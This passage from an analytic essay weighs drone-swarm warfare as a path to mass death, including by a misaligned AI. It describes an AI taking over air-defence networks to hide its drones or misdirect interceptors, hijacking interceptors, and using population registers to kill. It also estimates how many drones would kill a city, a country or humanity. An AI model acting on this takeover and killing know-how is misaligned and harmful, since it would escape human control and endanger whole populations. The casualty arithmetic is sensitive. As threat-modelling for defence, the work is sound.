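Whether cheap autonomy favours attackers or defenders depends on the type of drone. It has favoured defenders against Shaheds, which are large, fly in steady paths and cost ten times as much as an interceptor. In cities, it probably favours attackers who use small drones, because defenders still can't reliably detect the drones or cover every target, and the attacker can choose where to strike. That could change if cheap sensors let defenders see small drones between buildings. No army has sent thousands of autonomous drones into a city at once, so this judgement about cities hasn't been tested on a large scale.

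Attackers can also hold back a new weapon until they have it in large numbers, whereas defenders must usually see it before they know what to build. Better defences wouldn't remove this advantage. Russia's jet drones were sighted in summer 2025, and Ukraine still wasn't ready for them a year later.

### Attacking the force behind the drones

People can defend themselves without shooting down every drone if they can stop an AI from making, charging or directing them. An AI with factories and data centres would have the same problem as people defending against drones, because it would have to protect many fixed places and people could choose which to attack.

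RUSI reports that only a handful of the hundreds of drones in a typical Ukrainian raid on Russia get through, but that these often do major damage because oil and gas sites burn easily and are spread across the country. Russia has had to move air defences away from the front to protect them. Fuel depots, transformers and chemical plants would be similar targets for an AI.

Attacks on factories take time to work. In April 2024, Ukraine first struck the industrial zone in Tatarstan where Russia makes Shahed-type drones, but Harasym and colleagues report that new assembly buildings were still going up there in 2026. Cutting off the supply of a scarce part may do more. Welsch finds that Russia can't make enough jet engines and has to buy expensive ones from China, which slows production. Neither method affects drones that already exist, so an AI with a large stockpile could fight for some time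 without its factories.

Charging a million small drones once a day would take an average of about 10 megawatts, which five large diesel generators could supply. This assumes 250 watt-hours per battery, the figure implied by Feldmann and Keselman's estimate. It would be harder for an AI to get the electricity and the drones to the same places and keep machines or people there to connect them. Launch sites have to be within a short flight of the victims, so defenders would know roughly where to look, and vehicles and workers moving between drones would be easier to spot than the drones themselves.

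Communications are a better target. In February 2026 SpaceX restricted its Starlink satellite service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops were using without permission. Governments could cut off an AI's communications by shutting down mobile networks, internet cables and satellite links. This would also cut off their own emergency services, unless those had separate radios. And drones with software running on board would keep attacking until their batteries ran out.

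Data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The largest AI data centres use around a gigawatt of power, a hundred times what charging those million drones would take, and usually depend on outside power lines. But an AI that needed only a few thousand copies of itself could run in a much smaller building, and there are thousands of data centres worldwide. If nobody knew which ones it was using, governments might have to switch off computers that hospitals, banks and their own armies needed.

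Destroying a force's leadership doesn't necessarily stop it. American and Israeli strikes in 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader and several senior commanders. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) found that Iran quickly organised sustained attacks despite damage to its command system. Iran attacked the Emirates for five weeks before the ceasefire on 8 April, according to Tel Aviv University's Elrom Center (2026). Iran had people to carry on, but an AI could achieve something similar by giving its drones and ground machines instructions to follow if they lost contact.

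All of this assumes that people know they are fighting an AI and are willing to bomb what it controls. If the AI ran a country's weapons factories with the government's approval, foreign states could not attack the factories without starting a war.

### If the attack is a surprise, or the AI runs the defences

Most cities outside war zones have almost no defence against drones beyond some jammers and detectors at airports, prisons and large events. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour from ten kilometres away would arrive in six minutes, and in that time officials would have to notice the attack, understand it and warn people. Ukrainians know what an air-raid alert means and where to go, but people elsewhere might go to the window to look instead of taking shelter.

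Surprise also lets an attacker strike the defences first, as Israel's teams did inside Iran in June 2025. This advantage would shrink quickly, though, because most people would be indoors within an hour or so, and within days soldiers could bring in guns, hang nets and search for launch sites. An AI would therefore gain most from surprise if it could do nearly all its killing in the first wave, which would require having a very large number of drones ready at once.

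An AI that ran the defences could make surprise last longer. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes a system of radars, other sensors and software that guides fighters and interceptors. A gun crew that Associated Press reporters visited near Kyiv watched the sky on a tablet connected to central radar. Ukraine's cheap weapons work in large part because of such a network. An AI that controlled it could remove its own drones from the screen, label them as friendly or send interceptors to the wrong place.

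Crews could still use their eyes and ears, as they did before they had tablets, but they would do far worse against fast drones at night, when six seconds is very little time even with a warning. Countries could reduce this danger by giving some units their own sensors, keeping a way to fire without network authorisation, and not using the same AI for both attack and defence. Ukraine's mixture of old guns, imported missiles and drones from many makers provides some of this protection by accident.

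Mass-producing interceptors could also give a hostile AI more weapons. Interceptors are armed or fast enough to kill, and a country that wanted to protect its cities would store them in and around those cities. If software flew them without crews, an AI that took control of them would already have weapons near the people it wanted to kill. Interceptors carry too little explosive to be much use against people indoors, and their software is designed to find aircraft. But if the AI could change that software, it could use them to kill people in the street. A country could keep people in charge of arming and releasing interceptors, but then it would again be short of crews and would respond more slowly to a real attack.

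## How many drones would it take to kill a large part of a population?

A rough estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

drones needed = deaths ÷ (arrival rate × deaths per arrival)

The arrival rate is the share of launched drones that reach a person. If one drone in four reaches somebody and kills them, an attacker needs four drones for each death. Nobody knows what share of drones would reach and kill someone in such an attack.

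### The three inputs

In the model, killing half of a country's people takes half as many drones as killing all of them. In practice, the second half would be much harder to kill because they would have hidden or fled. An attacker who only wanted the state to collapse might need to kill far fewer people.

The arrival rate changes with the weather, the defences and what people are doing, so a rate from the first hour of an attack would be wrong a week later. Choussat's figure for some types of drone works out at one in four, but it comes from a war between armies.

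Each drone that reaches a crowd can kill far more than one person, as at the graduation ceremony in Homs. Elsewhere, the average is usually below one death per drone that arrives, because many wounded people survive. Among Russian soldiers whom Ukraine counts as drone casualties, between a third and two thirds die. Wounded civilians might be more likely to survive than these soldiers if they are near a working hospital, and less likely in a besieged city.

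Drone attacks around Kherson, a Ukrainian city across a river from Russian positions, give a rough value for the last two inputs combined. Russia attacked the surrounding region with drones about 4,200 times between the start of September and part of October 2024. The attacks killed 14 people and injured 209, according to Ukrinform's *Since beginning of October, Russian troops have attacked Kherson region from drones*. That is about 300 attacks per death, whereas Ukraine uses roughly 6 to 50 drones for each Russian soldier it kills.

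Figures from 2026 are similar. The local news site MOST (2026) reports 935 drone attacks on the city and its surroundings in one week, and 18 deaths there from all Russian shelling in January. If that week was typical of January, there were about 230 drone attacks per death, and more if other weapons caused some of the deaths. Officials also said that Ukrainian forces had stopped 96 per cent of the drones used against the region. Ukraine destroys a far smaller share of small drones along the whole front, so the officials may have counted only detected drones.

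Kherson's people have had years to adapt. *A 'human safari'* (Tokariuk, 2025) describes how they stay indoors on clear days, shelter under trees and hang nets over the roads. A city taken by surprise would lose many more people per drone at first. According to MOST, Russia made more than 37,500 drone attacks on the city and region between January and April 2026, and tens of thousands of people still live in the city. Some of those attacks were aimed at vehicles or buildings, and one drone may account for several attacks, so 300 attacks per death isn't a true measure of accuracy.

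### Turchin's estimate for all of humanity

The main published attempt to apply this arithmetic to the whole world is a 2018 paper by Turchin, who worked for a foundation that supports research on extending life. He assumed that the drones never fail and are already in place everywhere. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and allowed one drone per person at $30 each, the price of a small camera drone on a Chinese shopping site, for a total of $300 billion. He thought neither terrorists nor superpowers could pay that, and concluded that the drones of the time posed no global risk.

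The sum is under a third of annual US defence spending, so it is less prohibitive than he suggests. But a $30 camera drone isn't a weapon, and real drones often fail. At $500 each, with one in four reaching its target, killing everyone would cost about 50 times as much as he calculated.

Turchin's first condition for drones to become a global danger is a lower price. He assumes a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, which allows $10 per drone, and thinks the price might have to fall below $1. He expects mass production to help, because by one industrial rule of thumb, making a thousand times as many of something cuts its unit cost to a seventh, which would bring a drone down to about $1.30. Eight years later, an FPV drone still costs about $500, although it is larger than the drone he had in mind and carries a weapon.

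His second condition is range. Small drones in 2018 flew for about ten minutes and covered one or two kilometres, and he thinks an attack would need drones that could reach more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with the help of larger aircraft. Even with that range, he expects people on remote islands to survive. Weight is part of the problem, because a billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes.

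The attacker would also need extra drones to get past defences and kill the people sheltering behind them. Turchin allows hundreds of drones for each death in a bunker, warship or defended base, but so few people are in such places that this adds only about a billion drones to his total. He assumes that everyone else is practically defenceless, because people can't live in their basements for more than a few days. Experience in Kherson suggests that this is too pessimistic, since people there don't stay in basements all the time and ordinary precautions still seem to save a great many of them.

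Finally, somebody would need a reason to build such a force, and he thinks a cold war, a world war or the failure of many states might provide one. He also assumes that superintelligent AI arrives late, because it would be the greater danger if it came earlier. But he allows for a misaligned "mild superintelligence" that has no time to invent its own weapons and takes over an army's existing robots, including its drones.

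Turchin gives drone swarms about a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He doesn't calculate this from his conditions, so it is best read as a judgement that extinction is possible but unlikely. He thinks drones are much more likely to add to a wider catastrophe. In a world war, nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, disease would spread to remote places, and drones would kill people the other weapons had missed. Drones that killed nine people in ten would leave hundreds of millions alive, but the survivors might lose the technology they depended on.

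In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke considered whether drone swarms could meet a lower threshold of at least a million deaths across several world regions within a few years. They doubted that swarms would do so soon, partly because the world made too few military drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine now makes that many drones in under two hours, though most are much smaller.

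At four drones per death, a million deaths would take 4 million drones, or about five months of Ukraine's output. The production argument therefore no longer rules out a catastrophe of that size. Maas and colleagues give two other reasons for doubt, which hold up better. Somebody would still have to get the drones to their victims, and states that want to threaten mass death already have more destructive weapons.

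### Worked examples with current figures

To kill all 8 billion people in the world, an attacker would need 32 billion drones if one in four reached its target and each of those killed one person. At $500 each, the drones would cost $16 trillion, more than five years of the world's military spending. Ukraine's factories, at 10 million drones a year, would take 3,200 years to make them.

Under the same assumptions, a city of 1 million people would require 4 million drones, costing $2 billion. A country of 50 million would require 200 million drones, which would cost $100 billion and equal 20 years of Ukraine's output. In the table below, each row after the first changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

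| Assumption | City of 1 million | Country of 50 million | World of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in four arrives and kills one person | 4 million | 200 million | 32 billion |
| Half arrive | 2 million | 100 million | 16 billion |
| One in 20 arrives | 20 million | 1 billion | 160 billion |
| Half of those reached survive | 8 million | 400 million | 64 billion |
| Each arrival kills ten people | 400,000 | 20 million | 3.2 billion |
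| The attacker kills half the population | 2 million | 100 million | 16 billion |

Using Kherson's rate of 300 attacks per death would change the results far more than any row in the table. If each attack used up one drone, it would take 300 million drones for the city, 15 billion for the country and 2.4 trillion for the world.

The cost is much lower under the most favourable published assumptions. The campaigners' figure of $400 per death comes from *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, which argues that killer drones would be about as cost-effective as nuclear weapons against a city and much cheaper to develop. At that rate, the cost would be $20 billion for the country and $3.2 trillion for the world.

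Faster production would matter more than a lower price. At a billion drones a year, which Feldmann and Keselman think China could make, producing the number in the first row of the table would take about a day and a half for the city, ten weeks for the country and 32 years for the world. On most of these assumptions, a large industrial country could therefore make enough drones to kill a city's people, and perhaps a country's. Even a billion a year would be too slow for the whole world unless each drone killed many people or industry had expanded enormously.

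### Getting drones to people

The model assumes every drone can reach every person, but a drone with a range of 10 kilometres covers a circle of only about 314 square kilometres. Three such circles have roughly the area of Kyiv. Covering a country the size of Ukraine, about 600,000 square kilometres, would take about 1,900 circles, and covering all the world's land outside Antarctica would take more than 400,000. These numbers are too low for complete coverage because the circles would have to overlap to leave no gaps.

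An attacker wouldn't need to cover the whole area to kill half of a population, because most people live in towns and cities. Reaching the rest would take far more sites, with fewer victims at each one. Drones left over in one place would be no use in another unless something moved them. These problems raise the number of drones needed much more for a country than for a city.

### Shelter and falling returns

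Shelter also raises the number of drones needed, because it lowers the arrival rate after the first hours. Fleeing has a similar effect, because people who leave a crowded district for the countryside are harder to find. The table leaves out both effects because it uses a constant arrival rate.

A slightly better model lets the arrival rate fall in proportion to the number of people still alive. When half the population is dead, each new drone is half as likely to find a living person. The number needed is then:

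drones needed = population ÷ (starting arrival rate × deaths per arrival) × ln(1 ÷ share who survive)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. For the city of 1 million, with one drone in four arriving at first, the results are:

| Share of the city killed | Constant arrival rate | Falling arrival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 million | 2.8 million |
| 90 per cent | 3.6 million | 9.2 million |
| 99 per cent | 4 million | 18 million |

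Falling returns therefore make little difference to the number of drones needed to kill half of a city, but they greatly increase the number needed to kill nearly everybody. Even the second model underestimates the drones needed, because it assumes that survivors do nothing to protect themselves.

### Reusable machines

Some machines, such as Ukraine's heavier bombers, can attack more than once, which lowers the number needed. If each machine made ten times as many successful trips as the model assumes, the number needed worldwide would fall from 32 billion to 3.2 billion.

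The total work would fall much less, because each trip still needs a charged battery and a new load. Maas and colleagues similarly argue that when each machine carries enough to kill many people, the limit becomes the number of munitions rather than the number of aircraft.

### Deaths from hunger, cold and disease

Many people would die without being attacked by a drone, and this could reduce the number of drones needed more than any other factor. Choussat expects the aftermath of a large attack on a city to be much worse than the attack itself. If drones made the streets deadly for weeks, people couldn't fetch food or reach a doctor, and relief workers couldn't get in. The siege of Leningrad in the Second World War killed roughly 800,000 civilians, mostly through hunger and cold.

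Some who planned mass killing in that war understood this. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined "genocide", quoted a German field marshal as saying in 1943 that organised underfeeding was "better than machine guns", according to *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin*. Germany's "Hunger Plan" was meant to feed its army at the expense of people in the lands it occupied.

In most recent wars with good data, there were between 3 and 15 indirect deaths, from causes such as disease and hunger, for every violent death, according to a 2008 estimate by the Geneva Declaration, a diplomatic initiative on armed violence. If there were four indirect deaths for every violent one, the country of 50 million would need 40 million drones, or four years of Ukraine's output, instead of 200 million.

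But damage doesn't automatically lead to indirect deaths. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Three killed in overnight Russian drone strikes on Ukraine* (2026) reports that a Russian strike on one substation in February 2026 left about 80,000 people without power, on a night when drone strikes across Ukraine killed three people. Most people survive a power cut if engineers can repair the damage and neighbours, shops and hospitals keep working. The wars with the highest share of indirect deaths have mostly been in poor countries, where many people were already close to hunger. Rich countries have more stored food and better hospitals, but their people depend more on electricity, piped water and regular deliveries.

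A siege therefore needs fewer drones but more time. The attacker has to stop repairs and relief over a wide area for weeks or months, while people try to break the siege. Maas and colleagues accept that drone attacks on infrastructure could cause widespread chaos, but doubt the deaths would pass their threshold of a million.

### How past mass killings compare

People with older weapons have killed much faster than any drone force has. Germany and its collaborators murdered about 1.47 million Jews in 100 days in 1942, or 14,700 a day, according to calculations by Lewi Stone cited in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide* (Tammes, 2022). The Rwandan genocide killed about 800,000 people in 100 days in 1994, or 8,000 a day, though scholars still dispute the total. Ukraine's drone force, the largest in the world, killed somewhere between 340 and 670 Russian soldiers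 a day in 2026.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Ukraine is fighting an army and isn't trying to exterminate a population. Russia's attacks on civilians, terrible as they are, aren't an attempt at extermination either. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that the United Nations has counted almost 18,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine from all weapons since February 2022. The killers in Rwanda murdered that many people in a little over two days.

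Tammes warns that daily totals also depend on how many people the killers were trying to murder. A fairer measure is deaths per person-month, where a person-month is one person living through one month. The rate for Rwanda's Tutsi minority was 396 deaths per 1,000 person-months, compared with 223 for the Jews in Stone's data during the three worst months of 1942. About 14 per cent of Rwanda's 930,000 Tutsis survived.

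Even at the pace of 1942, killing a million people would take 68 days, killing 50 million more than nine years, and killing 8 billion about 1,500 years. That pace was not an upper limit, however. Stone explains in The Conversation that the killing slowed because hardly any Jews were left in the area.

Operation Reinhard, the German plan to murder the Jews of occupied Poland, killed about 1.7 million people, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The officer in charge reported a staff of 434, according to Arad's *Operation Reinhard*. That is nearly 4,000 victims for each staff member, but the 434 can't include everyone who made the killing possible. Each of the three camps also had 60 to 120 auxiliary guards and 600 to 1,000 prisoners whom the Germans forced to work. Police emptied the ghettos, railways carried the victims, and officials timed the trains to match the camps'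 capacity.

A massacre in the same region in November 1943 required many more people to carry out. Almost 3,000 members of the SS and police murdered more than 42,000 Jews in two days, according to the Jewish Museum in Prague's *Operations Reinhard and Erntefest*. That is about 14 victims for each perpetrator. In Rwanda, courts found about 230,000 people guilty of violent offences in the 1994 genocide, according to *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023). That is three or four deaths for each person convicted.

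Individual perpetrators varied widely around these averages. In Rwanda, 11 per cent of the violent offenders committed a quarter of the violent crimes. Human Rights Watch reports that some soldiers with machine guns killed dozens or hundreds of people, while groups armed with clubs sometimes killed a single person together. Weapons clearly mattered, but they don't explain why so few victims escaped.

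In both countries the killers already had access to their victims. Germany had registered Jews and confined them in ghettos, and told them they were going to labour camps. In Rwanda neighbours often knew who was Tutsi, and men at roadblocks checked identity cards. Drones sent into an unprepared city would have to search for people who knew they were in danger and could hide.

Drones could nevertheless remove one limit on past killers, the need for willing people. Rogall attributes the speed of the killing in Rwanda to mass participation by ordinary civilians. Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, finds that mass killing usually begins with a small group of powerful leaders and often lacks the wider society's active support. Those leaders still needed people to carry out their orders. An AI would need far fewer people if its machines could search for victims and reload and repair one another.

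An AI that also ran a government might have population registers, police who obeyed it and control over food supplies. It could then kill as many people with far fewer drones than in the model's estimate, because most of the drones would only have to stop people from leaving.
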